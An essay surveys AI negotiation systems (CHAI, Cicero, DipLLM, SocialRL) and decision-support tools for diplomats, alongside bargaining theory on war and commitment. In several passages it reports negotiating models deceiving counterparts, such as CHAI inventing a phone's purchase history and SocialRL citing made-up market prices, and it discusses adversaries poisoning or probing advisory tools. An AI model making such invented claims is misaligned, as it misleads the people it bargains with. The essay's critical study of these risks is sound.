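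Against five simulated buyers, the version of CHAI with the penalty closed 88.7% of its sales and earned 67% of the list price on average, counting failed sales as zero. The same kind of language model without a value function closed 32.9% and earned 21%. In one chat, a person offered this second model $3,000 a month for a flat listed at $3,395, and it countered with $2,200. Given the same bid, CHAI asked for $3,300 and got it.

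The gain over imitation is therefore large, but an older system with hand-designed negotiating moves earned 66% of the list price, statistically no different from CHAI's share. Sixteen people who haggled with CHAI rated its conversation above that of two rivals, but we can't tell from those ratings whether it would get better prices from people.

Verma and colleagues concede that nothing in CHAI's reward encourages it to be truthful. In one of their sample chats, CHAI told a buyer that it had bought an iPhone new from an Apple Store and used it for only a month. Neither claim was in the advert, which described the phone as unscratched and in great condition and explained that its owner had upgraded.

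### From DipNet to Cicero

The board game *Diplomacy* is a much harder test. Seven players, each running a European power in the early twentieth century, compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Every turn they negotiate privately in pairs, with no promise binding, and then reveal their moves all at once. A player needs 18 centres to win and can rarely capture them without help, so everyone has to cooperate with people who may betray them.

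Early agents played a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players. In 2019 Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet to imitate human play, using about 150,000 games. Later agents built on its design with reinforcement learning, and one of them, DORA, learned without any human games.

In balanced two-player games with strictly opposed interests, such as chess, certain self-play methods approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee disappears once players need allies. A program may learn to cooperate very well with copies of itself but make moves that people find baffling. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that a self-play method with superhuman results in two-player versions of the game did poorly when playing with several people, because its play didn't fit what potential human allies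 expected. Governments in a crisis face a similar problem, since a signal is useless if the other side misreads it.

Their answer was Cicero, Meta's program, whose training rewards good results but charges a price for straying from human play. The planning method assumes that each player i tries to maximise:

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

- π_i is the player's policy, meaning the probability of choosing each possible move this turn, and π_−i stands for the policies of the other six players.
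- u_i is the score the player can expect from that policy, given what the others do. Cicero estimates it with a value function that it learned through self-play.
- τ_i is the anchor policy. It gives the probability that a person in the same position, after the same messages, would choose each move, according to a model that imitates human games.
- D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π_i is from τ_i. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the player relies on moves that people seldom make.
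- λ sets the price of that distance.
- U_i is what remains after subtracting the price from the expected score.

For example, suppose people in some position support their ally 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. Attacking has an expected score of 0.30, and supporting has 0.20. The distance from human play is about 2.3 for always attacking and about 0.1 for always supporting. With λ at 0.1, attacking is worth 0.30 − 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.07 and supporting is worth 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the player supports the ally. With λ at 0.003, the distance hardly matters and the player attacks.

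Cicero gave human-like play a weight of 0.003 when it chose its own moves and a larger weight when it predicted other players' moves. Its predictions therefore stayed close to how people usually play, while its own moves could depart further from that when doing so improved its expected results.

The planner passed its "intents", meaning the move Cicero planned and the move it was trying to get its partner to make, to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which wrote the messages. This model had been trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games, part of a set of 125,261. The researchers had automatically labelled each message with the moves it implied, so the model could turn a plan to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help into a polite request for support there. A series of filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away information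 an enemy could use.

Cicero planned again whenever a message arrived. In one illustration, it plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees to withdraw, Cicero moves its fleet back. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero prepares for an attack. If England agrees but also asks France to pull its armies out of two provinces, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because withdrawing both would leave it too exposed.

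Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's messages as largely honest. This came from the design, which matched each message to the move Cicero planned at that moment. That plan could still change before the turn ended, and filters held back messages that revealed too much. Even so, the contrast with *Deal or No Deal?* is encouraging. Designers can restrict deception, at least in a game, and still have a strong negotiator.

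Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy between August and October 2022, and the researchers didn't tell its 82 opponents during play that they were facing a machine. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal split among the seven players in a game would give each about 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

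These are strong results against real people, which few other studies in this field have. But the score combines tactical skill with skill at talking, so it doesn't show how much the messages contributed. Negotiation turns lasted only five minutes, and the researchers suspect that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's occasional mistakes. Cicero also evaluated its messages only in terms of the current turn, without modelling how a broken promise might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, let alone over the years that two foreign ministries deal with each other. Other researchers have since used agents of this kind to advise human players, which is closer to decision support.

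### DipLLM and SocialRL

More recent work starts from general-purpose language models. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained one, DipLLM, to play *Diplomacy* without messages. A player with many units can have up to 10⁶⁴ combinations of orders in a turn, far too many for a model to evaluate at once. DipLLM therefore chooses orders one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, with about 26 options for each unit. Its training data came from games played by DipNet, improved by a planning method that again stayed close to human play.

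DipLLM averaged 23.0% of the score in a mixed group of programs, compared with 20.8% for Cicero and 1.8% for DipNet. The researchers ran those games without Cicero's planning search to save time, but DipLLM also won more than an equal share against copies of Cicero that used it. They say DipLLM needed 1.5% of the training data that Cicero needed, but they estimated Cicero's figure from its use of computer chips. The programs couldn't exchange messages in these games, so the improvement is in choosing moves and has little to do with negotiating.

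Other studies include the conversation between players. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game. The software prompts each model to record the moves it has agreed to and whether it means to carry them out, so researchers can compare promises with intentions. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in players' messages, such as reassuring an ally, and relates them to success in the game. These labels are useful because a negotiator can't tell from a win alone which part of the conversation helped.

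SocialRL is the most ambitious recent attempt to train bargaining itself. Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research published it in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (August 2026). They start from the premise that the habits of a pleasant assistant make a model a poor representative. The small model they used, with 4 billion parameters, was an extreme case of this. When it acted as a buyer in a simulated marketplace, 62% of its opening messages revealed the most it could pay or stated its budget.

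The model was trained on six tasks: dividing books, hats and balls as in 2017, sharing out camping supplies, haggling over Craigslist goods, agreeing a job contract, scheduling a meeting and buying in a marketplace. Each negotiation ended with a single reward between 0 and 1. In the marketplace, 0 meant paying the buyer's maximum or failing to agree, and 1 meant paying the lowest price the seller would accept. The model's average marketplace reward rose from 0.174 to 0.838, and it stopped revealing the most it would pay.

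A Craigslist example shows how training changed the way the model bargained. An item was listed at $275, and the buyer hoped to pay $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, rejected $250, and settled at $190.

A single version trained on all six tasks averaged 0.627, about the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). It scored well below GPT-5.5, which reached 0.708 without this training. Targeted training can therefore offset a large disadvantage in size, but a newer general model may still bargain better. Hua and colleagues report no trial against people, which is where the 2017 system had problems.

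Bluffing also reappeared. In the Craigslist task, the share of the model's messages that cited market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6% after an initial stage of imitation. The task supplied no market prices, so the model had made some of them up. Hua and colleagues treat this as a limitation. The model picked up the habit through imitation, and the reward in later training depended only on the final price, so it did not penalise invented ones. The consequences would be more serious than a lost sale if a foreign minister repeated an invented precedent in a negotiation.

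In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues measured how well their models inferred a counterpart's preferences and how well they predicted its next action. Better prediction went along with better deals, while better knowledge of preferences made little difference. If this holds outside games, a reliable forecast of how Beijing will respond to a particular offer would be more useful than a briefing on what it wants, though the forecast is also much harder to check in advance.

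### What the games supply

All these systems had three things that a diplomat in a crisis lacks.

*Diplomacy* and Craigslist bargaining have fixed rules. A *Diplomacy* player can't invent a new kind of unit or bring in an eighth power, and a buyer and seller on Craigslist negotiate only the terms of a sale. In Slunkin's blockade, however, Beijing could respond at another shoal, cut off a mineral export or do something that nobody in Washington had listed.

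Outcomes are easy to score in games and sales, where anyone can count supply centres or read the final price. Lewis and colleagues chose negotiation partly because "success is easy to measure". Verma and colleagues say their choice of task was limited because few public datasets of purposeful conversation have an objective goal. Diplomatic cables and peace agreements don't include a numerical score.

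The developers can also replay the game as often as they like. Training Cicero's planner used up to 448 graphics processors to play repeated games, according to Xu and colleagues. Offline learning removes the need for replays during training, but developers still have to test the resulting system. CHAI's developers ran 200 test negotiations against each simulated buyer. Developers could test a system repeatedly on a naval blockade only in a simulator, and the simulated Beijing may be no more realistic than the partner that the 2017 system learned to wear down.

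The researchers claim fairly little about real diplomacy. Lewis and colleagues call their work "a step towards real-world applications" of methods from game-playing programs. Verma and colleagues have personal assistants in mind, and warn that CHAI's exact design may not carry over to other tasks, although they think scoring candidate replies would help in any conversation with a goal. Bakhtin and colleagues present *Diplomacy* as a setting for studying how people and machines coordinate. Hua and colleagues want software that can haggle or arrange meetings for its user. None of them proposes using such systems to advise a government in a crisis, so people who cite game-playing programs as a model for foreign ministries are going further than the researchers who built them.

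SocialRL offers the best evidence on how well negotiating skill transfers between tasks. Skill transferred best between games with the same structure, and practice at one game sometimes lowered scores in others. Practice on Craigslist raised the model's marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, because both tasks are about a single price. Practice at scheduling meetings lowered its Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167 and its job-contract score from 0.479 to 0.311. None of the six games lets a player use force if the talks fail, so good results in them are weak evidence that a system could advise on crisis bargaining.

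## The view that machines should do bounded tasks and people should decide

A more cautious group doubts that anyone can train software to handle a whole negotiation, and would give it only small tasks whose results a person can inspect. One tool might list everyone with a say in a dispute, while another tracks changes to a draft. The official responsible for the outcome then combines the results and decides. *AI for Diplomats*, a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center, takes roughly this view. It says AI can organise information, find patterns and generate options, but cannot wholly replace people's intuition, ethics, relationships and judgement.

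Charlie Pozniak, a research fellow at the centre, explained the reasoning at a conference in India, transcribed in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). A chatbot's fluent answers about world politics are hard to verify, and nobody can see inside the model to find out why it gave them. Governments, however, have to explain why a recommendation shaped a treaty as it did. Pozniak would therefore combine language models with older methods such as game theory, and keep the tools modular so that users can see which program supported which part of the analysis.

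### What humanitarian negotiators wanted

The most detailed evidence on what negotiators want from such tools comes from frontline humanitarian negotiators, the aid workers who persuade governments and armed groups to let help through. They are usually unarmed and often negotiate with people who are armed.

For *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024), Ma, Mei and colleagues recruited negotiators through a professional network's e-mail list. They first interviewed 14 negotiators, mostly for 45 to 60 minutes each, about how they worked and how they used ChatGPT. Then 18 others planned negotiations from anonymised real cases while sharing their screens over Zoom. Each spent about 20 minutes on one case with ChatGPT and about 20 minutes on a second case with a tool the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then compared the two tools in an interview.

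The new tool needed no prompts to turn the case file into a summary of what the two sides agreed on and what they disputed. In a training example, an aid agency and a governor agree that displaced people are stuck at a border and that nobody should starve. They disagree about how many people there are and whether the agency has a right to reach them.

For each issue, the tool then laid out possible outcomes in order of risk to the user's side. It marked where each party would walk away and where an outcome would break its principles. Clicking an outcome produced an editable table of risks, such as those to field staff or local communities. The tool did not recommend a strategy.

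Participants generally preferred this to ChatGPT's advice. One objected to being told what to "prioritize and avoid", because she might accept more risk when more lives were at stake. Another, who worked in Japan, said that advice to seek public support might suit America or Europe, but that people in Japan don't trust nonprofits. Both knew things that were missing from the case file and could have reversed a recommendation.

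Participants expected the tools to help most with preparation, such as condensing years of meeting minutes. Once talks begin, a negotiator relies on tone of voice, body language and trust. One participant drank tea with a counterpart for weeks before the counterpart would discuss business. Internet connections in the field are also often slow.

Training has neither problem, and it is badly needed. A negotiator who had lost 22 colleagues to violence hoped that AI could help newcomers build skills without facing hostile environments. Ma and colleagues recommend prioritizing training and knowledge-sharing over live support.

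The study is good evidence of what these negotiators liked, but it doesn't show that the new tool led to better plans, because nobody graded them. Everyone used ChatGPT first, because starting with the new tool might have changed how they approached the task, but this practice may have made the session with the new tool easier. Many participants were confident that their habit of checking facts with colleagues would catch the software's mistakes. Ma and colleagues want further research on this, since people in other studies often relied on AI too much.

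### Five stages and a border clash

Pozniak and Sania propose a way to test bounded tools. They think it makes little sense to ask whether a model is good at foreign policy, but it is possible to check whether it cited a treaty accurately. They divide the work into five stages, each with its own tests:

| Stage | Task | Output | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Map the actors and their constraints | A map of who wants what and what limits them | Coverage, sources, marking of uncertainty, omissions |
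| Analyse | Detect signs of escalation | A risk assessment linked to evidence | Accuracy of probabilities, resistance to deception, false alarms, whether caveats survive |
| Strategise | Generate options | A menu of possible policies | Trade-offs, legality, peaceful alternatives, objections from a critic |
| Execute | Review draft language | Flagged clauses, caveats and obligations | Accurate citations, handling of ambiguity, tracking of obligations, when to call in a person |
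| Monitor | Track compliance | An assessment and a list of unresolved issues | Sources, consistency over time, handling of conflicting reports, when to call in a person |

An invented crisis shows how the stages fit together. Soldiers from Norland and Sudland exchange fire at a disputed bridge, and four of them die. Norland's foreign minister has until morning to respond.

During research, the software maps Sudland's president, its army chief and a neighbouring state that guaranteed a border protocol in 1994. It misses the provincial governor who pays the militia at the bridge, because hardly anyone has written about him. Norland's former consul in the province notices the omission and adds him. Testers could look for this weakness in advance by deleting every document about a known actor and checking whether the software reports a gap.

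Maps based on past behaviour can also mislead. In the session that Digital Watch transcribed, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, described how 193 countries negotiated an agreement on AI ethics. She said some countries that usually oppose international agreements sided with countries that usually support them, because neither group wanted UNESCO to have a role in the field.

The software reports that Sudland has cancelled army leave and moved fuel towards the border. Even a good detector will raise many false alarms, because most clashes don't spread. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 border clashes lead to a wider attack, and that the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about 16% of its alarms will be correct. The minister needs to see that figure beside the warning, along with the caveat that Sudland moves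 fuel every autumn for exercises. An analyst also has to consider whether Sudland leaked the leave order to frighten Norland.

The strategic options include closing the crossing, sending reinforcements, asking the guarantor for observers, and proposing a joint inquiry while both armies pull back. A lawyer rules out closing the crossing because the 1994 protocol forbids it. A colleague assigned to challenge each option points out that Sudland could use an inquiry to gain time. The minister still chooses the inquiry but sets a deadline for it.

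Sudland's draft requires both armies to return to "their positions before the incident". The software flags the phrase because Norland dates the incident to Monday's shooting, while Sudland dates it to May, when Norland built a fence. The minister's lawyers replace the phrase with map coordinates.

Suppose software is monitoring an agreement that gives both armies ten days to withdraw five kilometres. On day eleven, satellite images show vehicles inside the zone, and Sudland says they belong to a road crew. The software should report both the images and Sudland's explanation, and let a person decide whether the vehicles violate the agreement instead of choosing the likelier answer itself.

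Pozniak and Sania want responsibility to return to an accountable person at each point. They would also compare staff working alone, the model working alone, and the two together. This is the right comparison, because a tool can pass its own tests and still make a team slower or more careless. However, the five stages are a proposal, and Pozniak and Sania have not published test results. Passing all five tests would not show that the stages work well in sequence, because an early omission can carry into later stages. If the former consul had been away, the governor would have been missing from the map, and probably from every option on the menu.

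### Yemen

Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter (2022), in *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning*, worked with mediators who ran unofficial and semi-official dialogues. These dialogues supported the UN envoy but were separate from the UN's own negotiations. The mediators had about 178,000 words of notes from 14 sessions in 2018 and 2019, which a translator had put into English.

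The first tool sorted every comment into 18 issues that the mediators had chosen. It searched for related words as well as exact matches, so a search for "state institutions" also found comments about ministries. A mediator could then use a spreadsheet to look up what one party had said about natural resources in 2019. Several researchers had previously spent weeks sorting comments by hand. A second tool grouped the comments without a prepared list and identified topics such as disarmament and the role of the UN, which the mediators had not listed separately.

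The third tool tried to measure how far apart the parties were. A language model called BERT converted each party's comments on an issue into a list of numbers. The program compared two parties' lists, a and b, with a standard formula:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. But it compares language, not policy, and a party that demands a presidential council will use many of the same words as one that rejects it. The data were also so thin that changing 10% of one party's text shifted the result by about as much as the parties differed from each other.

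Even so, the parties' positions appeared to converge from 2018 to 2019. This may be partly an illusion, because the amount of text on each issue roughly doubled over that period. In an appendix, Arana-Catania and colleagues show that long texts look alike under this kind of measure whatever they are about. For example, G. K. Chesterton's detective stories and Walt Whitman's poems score as more similar when more of each is compared.

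The researchers advise mediators to check any convergence against the transcripts, but busy officials may not. When the mediators presented the work to a foreign ministry's mediation unit, the unit's immediate reaction was that it could be a great tool for measuring whether they were having an impact.

The mediators liked the tools, and their leader said the results generally matched the team's understanding at the time. But the talks stopped around the time the project ended, so the mediators had not used the tools on a new session. The sorting tool is the more convincing, because a mediator who doubts where it put a comment can read the comment, but she can't check a distance between two parties in the same way.

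### Tools in development at the Belfer Center and CSIS

Pozniak and Sania both work on the Belfer Center's project to develop its own negotiation tools, formerly called Move37 and now Computational Statecraft. At the Indian conference, Pozniak divided negotiation into research, analysis, strategy and execution. The later paper uses similar stages but adds monitoring. He imagined software that would write biographies of the other side's negotiators, test strategies in simulation and translate during talks. The Belfer Center (2026) advertised a demonstration of the project's product work for that April but did not describe the product. Its *Computational Statecraft* promises both language models and numerical simulators but reports no test results.

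CSIS's work is further along. Its Futures Lab has been trying out ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek for drafting peace agreements, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, which cites NPR. The Economist reports that the project behind the lab's settlement simulator draws on 374 peace agreements and data from experts playing out negotiations. The simulator fits the bounded approach fairly well because the user chooses the clauses, but a tired negotiator will probably look first at the ones its "Optimize Draft" button highlights.

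### Does the list already make the decision?

The most serious objection to bounded tools is that whoever writes the list of options makes part of the decision. Norland's list left out a telephone call to the Sudland commander at the bridge. Perhaps earlier commanders settled such clashes by telephone and nobody wrote it down, so the archive has no record that it works. The minister chooses from the options in front of her, and the file will show that a human decided. The order of the options may matter too. If reinforcements come first, they can look like the normal response, and the options below them like concessions.

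Both field studies show signs of this problem. Ma and colleagues report that, in a hostage case, ChatGPT gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers. Participants also complained that it didn't point out missing information, although one got it to ask questions by splitting up the task and giving explicit instructions. Newer models may do better.

In the Yemen project, the parties' positions looked closer when the software chose the topics than when the mediators did. Arana-Catania and colleagues suggest that reorganising the talks around the software's topics might make consensus easier to find. The mediators thought they could use the data to set the agenda and the order of discussion. If they did, a sorting tool could influence which compromises the parties discuss.

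Wording alone can change people's choices. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants chose a health programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same expected result. When another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Neither field study tested whether negotiators choose differently when the same options are reordered or reworded. An easy test would be to give diplomats five options in shuffled order and compare their choices.

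Defenders of bounded tools can reply that human advisers steer ministers too. A private secretary decides which cables reach the minister, and nobody tests him for omissions. Ministries can at least put software through the tests that Pozniak and Sania propose, including checks for missing actors and peaceful alternatives. They can also reduce the influence of the software's list of options by shuffling it and by having staff write down their own options before they see it.

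This reply works well for draft review, where a lawyer can read the whole text and look for what the software missed. It works less well for lists of options, because a test for omissions can find only the ones that the testers thought of. Software also creates a risk that private secretaries don't. Pozniak and Sania warn that when ministries and their allies rely on the same vendors and similar models, they may fail in the same way. A minister with a poor briefing can usually phone an ally whose staff prepared a separate one, but if both governments use the same model, the ally's list may be missing the same option.

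## The view that crisis bargaining defeats learned advice

Sceptics think these tools will fail in crisis bargaining, where diplomats would most want help. Even a very large archive of past negotiations can't reveal the other side's private information, and that side may gain by lying about it. The argument comes from research on why wars happen, most of which predates the software.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

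In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree in advance to the outcome the war would have produced. In his example, two players can divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even odds of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

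More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. Both then prefer peace if A's share of the prize lies between:

p − c_A and p + c_B

The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to walking away, and its limits are what each side expects to get without a deal. The range always exists if the prize can be divided and leaders don't prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average value.

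Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might still miss a deal in this range. A state may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or it may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He gave less weight to a third explanation, that some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Powell (2006) later argued that these cases are really commitment problems.

### Good advice that risks war

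Suppose Norland and Sudland, the invented states from the bridge clash, dispute a province worth 1 to each. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Sudland would win with probability 0.6 if its army is weak and 0.8 if it is strong, and only Sudland knows which it is. A weak Sudland expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it accepts no less than that. A strong Sudland accepts no less than 0.7. Norland makes one offer, and Sudland either accepts it or fights.

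| Norland's offer | If Sudland is weak | If Sudland is strong | Norland's expected gain if the chance of a strong Sudland is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Sudland accepts, Norland keeps 0.3 | Sudland accepts, Norland keeps 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | Sudland accepts, Norland keeps 0.5 | War, worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to Norland | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38 |

An adviser that maximises Norland's expected gain will therefore recommend offering 0.5, which carries a 30% risk of war. The calculation is correct, and political scientists call this a risk-return trade-off, as in UC San Diego's lecture outline *The Causes of War*. War would still be wasteful, because Norland would get 0.1 instead of the 0.3 it would have kept with the higher offer, while Sudland would get 0.7 either way.

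If q is the chance that Sudland is strong, the lower offer is worth 0.5 − 0.4q to Norland. The higher offer, 0.7, is worth 0.3 to Norland, so the two are equal when q is 50%. When q is above 50%, the adviser recommends the higher offer, which removes the risk of war.

An archive might show that 30% of armies like Sudland's turned out to be strong, but not whether this one is. If Norland could find out for certain, it would make the right offer every time and expect 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44, with no war. But a weak Sudland has good reason to hide its weakness, because it gets 0.7 instead of 0.5 if Norland believes it is strong.

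In Fearon's own model, the hidden fact is the opponent's cost of war rather than its strength. The result is similar. Unless war is very costly for the state making the demand, its best demand carries some risk of war.

### Why Norland can't simply ask

Norland could ask Sudland how strong it is, but a weak Sudland would give the same answer as a strong one. Fearon shows that when states face no penalty for what they say, the state making the demand learns nothing useful from the other's statements. Unless it chooses its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears.

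In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia or taking military action against it. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Software could have summarised the Russian message perfectly without helping anyone decide whether to believe it.

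An action that harms, or could harm, the state taking it can be more convincing. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing an alliance and making a public threat that would embarrass leaders at home if they backed down. The potential harm has to be large enough to deter a bluffer. A weak Sudland gains 0.2 by passing for strong, so mobilising at a loss of 0.05 is little evidence of strength, while mobilising at a loss of 0.3 would be much better evidence. However, actions that convince an opponent often do so by creating a real danger of war.

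Sometimes a state can't reveal its strength even if it wants to. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put its chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. An adviser trained on what Russia and most of Europe knew at the time would probably have shared their confidence.

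The argument so far assumes that leaders reason well from what they know. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) is a classic study of how leaders misread each other, often by fitting new evidence to existing beliefs. Similarly, Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders saw an opponent stand firm in a crisis and concluded that they were less likely to win a war than they had thought. A system trained by imitation learning could copy this failure from the record, and a tool built on the assumption that opponents are perfectly rational could mispredict real ones.

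### Promises that neither side believes

War can also happen when neither side has secrets. Suppose the province yields 1 a year and each government values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so all the income from this year onwards is worth 10 today. Sudland has a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year, but Norland is rearming, and from next year Sudland's chance will be 0.4. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the province.

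If Sudland attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, Norland can give it at most the whole of this year's income, which is worth 1. From next year, Norland only has to match what Sudland could get by fighting then, which is 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, or 2.7 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, so Sudland attacks.

In a better deal, Norland would give Sudland 0.65 of the income every year. This would be worth 6.5 to Sudland and 3.5 to Norland, which expects only 2 from war. But both governments know that a stronger Norland would want to renegotiate next year. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than because it fears being attacked later.

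He gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give up a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One main reason was that the Finns didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. A tool that scores each clause separately, as the CSIS simulator does, might rate the islands as an easy concession unless its experts had thought about the next demand.

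Past agreements may be more useful for making promises believable than for uncovering secrets, because they include provisions for monitoring, outside guarantors and phased withdrawals. The drafts in the CSIS study lacked these details.

### Prediction and judgment

Even with a perfect forecast, somebody has to decide what the outcomes are worth. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which sets the payoffs. In the first Norland example, the 30% chance that Sudland is strong is a prediction, while the cost of 0.1 that Norland assigns to war is partly a judgment. If Norland's minister sets that cost at 0.4 instead, the lower offer is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 0.29. The higher offer is worth 0.30, so the advice switches to the higher offer even though the prediction is the same.

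Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Using machines is dangerous when goals are clear but data are poor, because a machine may hit the wrong target with high confidence. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so people and machines should work together. They expect people to have the advantage where data are poor and judgment is hard, as in strategy and command.

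They are writing about armed forces, but most crisis bargaining fits this last description, because comparable crises are few and officials often disagree about what to give up to avoid a war. The argument does not rule out using software for bounded tasks within a crisis, such as finding a clause in an old treaty.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) concludes that greater military reliance on AI will make people more important in war. Their 2020 paper treated recent progress in AI as cheaper prediction. That description is less complete now that language models can also discuss what a government should value. Such discussion could help a minister notice a drawback she had overlooked, but she still has to decide how many lives a province is worth, and the model's fluency does not give it the authority to make that decision.

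### When the other side knows about the tool

A pattern in the record can disappear once an opponent knows that someone is relying on it. Suppose that in past disputes strong states mobilised 90% of the time and weak states 30% of the time. When Sudland mobilises, Norland's tool updates its estimate that Sudland is strong from 30% to:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56%

This is above 50%, so the tool recommends the higher offer. But if Sudland learns how the tool works, a weak Sudland has a reason to mobilise too, provided it would lose less by mobilising than the 0.2 it would gain. If weak states start to mobilise 90% of the time, mobilisation no longer reveals anything and the true chance is still 30%. The tool still calculates 56% and recommends offering 0.7 to a likely bluffer. Retraining would help only after enough new cases had accumulated, and by then opponents might have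 changed their behaviour again.

An opponent can also feed the tool false information. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to poison data and to change the problem once AI becomes good at solving it. Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) includes spoofing by hostile AI systems among the reasons governments often lack the data to avoid surprise. If Beijing knew that Slunkin's Morpheus counted silence from Chinese propaganda outlets as a reassuring sign, it could keep them silent while it prepared its next move.

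*Do Prediction Markets Aid Defenders in a Weak-Link Contest?* offers limited experimental evidence against this prediction. In its laboratory contest, defenders could consult a market that forecast the attacker's decisions, and the attackers did not change their behaviour. However, the defenders did not exploit the market's reliable information and won no more often, so the attackers had little reason to adapt. A government has a much stronger reason to adapt when its rival acts on forecasts from advisory software.

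Adapting is easier when both sides use similar models. If Norland and Sudland buy access to much the same language model, Sudland can test its moves without stealing Norland's tool. It can describe the crisis from Norland's point of view, ask for advice a thousand times and see which reported troop movements change the answer. Pozniak and Sania warn that reliance on a few common components gives counterparts weaknesses to exploit. The test would be imperfect, because Norland's classified files and instructions also affect its tool's advice, but it would be cheap and Norland might never find out.

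### Threats, promises and delegation

Handing part of a decision to software can also change whether the other side believes a threat. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained the logic with a house sale. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 claims he will pay no more than $16,000, and the seller doesn't believe him. The buyer then makes a binding bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total. If the seller knows about the bet and can't undo it, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

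A negotiator with visible instructions that nobody can change has a similar advantage. This matters most for a threat that a government would rather not carry out, such as massive retaliation for a small border incursion. Software that retaliated automatically, with no way to stop it, could make such a threat more believable. It would also remove the last chance to keep a faulty sensor from starting a war.

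Decision support does not bind a government in this way, because a person can reject the advice. A secret tool can't bind it either, since a commitment works only if the other side can see it. But a leak could weaken a threat. If Sudland learns that Norland's tool recommends the higher offer, the minister's refusal to make it will look like a bluff.

Delegation might make some promises more credible. Norland could agree to lift sanctions automatically when software that both sides have inspected confirms a troop withdrawal. Sudland would still need to know that Norland could not switch off the software or restore the sanctions the next day.

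Commitment is also dangerous if both sides try it. Schelling imagines a buyer and seller who each mail a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and the offers are incompatible, so there is no sale. If two governments use similar tools, and both tools recommend making a public commitment first, the governments could bind themselves to incompatible demands in the same way and go to war.

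Software can also make a government's behaviour harder to interpret. Raja Mohan recalls Balakrishnan's warning to the UN Security Council in September 2025 that diplomacy has long relied on the assumption that there is another human intelligence across the table. If Norland suddenly takes a harder line, Sudland may not know whether Norland's minister has become more determined or is just following a new recommendation from the software. Sudland would need to respond differently in each case, particularly if the next software update might reverse the advice.

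### How far the replies reach

Human advisers face the same uncertainty. Even Norland's best ambassador doesn't know how strong Sudland is, and leaders misjudged their opponents in 1904 and 1914. A tool can at least state its 30% estimate and show that its advice changes at 50%. It could also lower its estimate of Norland's chances when Sudland stands firm, a kind of revision that Fearon could not find leaders making. Brenner does not think AI can be relied on for judgment, but he expects it to improve short-term political forecasting.

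This is a good answer to the claim that private information makes software useless, but a less convincing answer to the problem of adaptation. Sudland can study an ambassador's past behaviour, but it can't question a copy of her a thousand times. Ambassadors also differ, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next.

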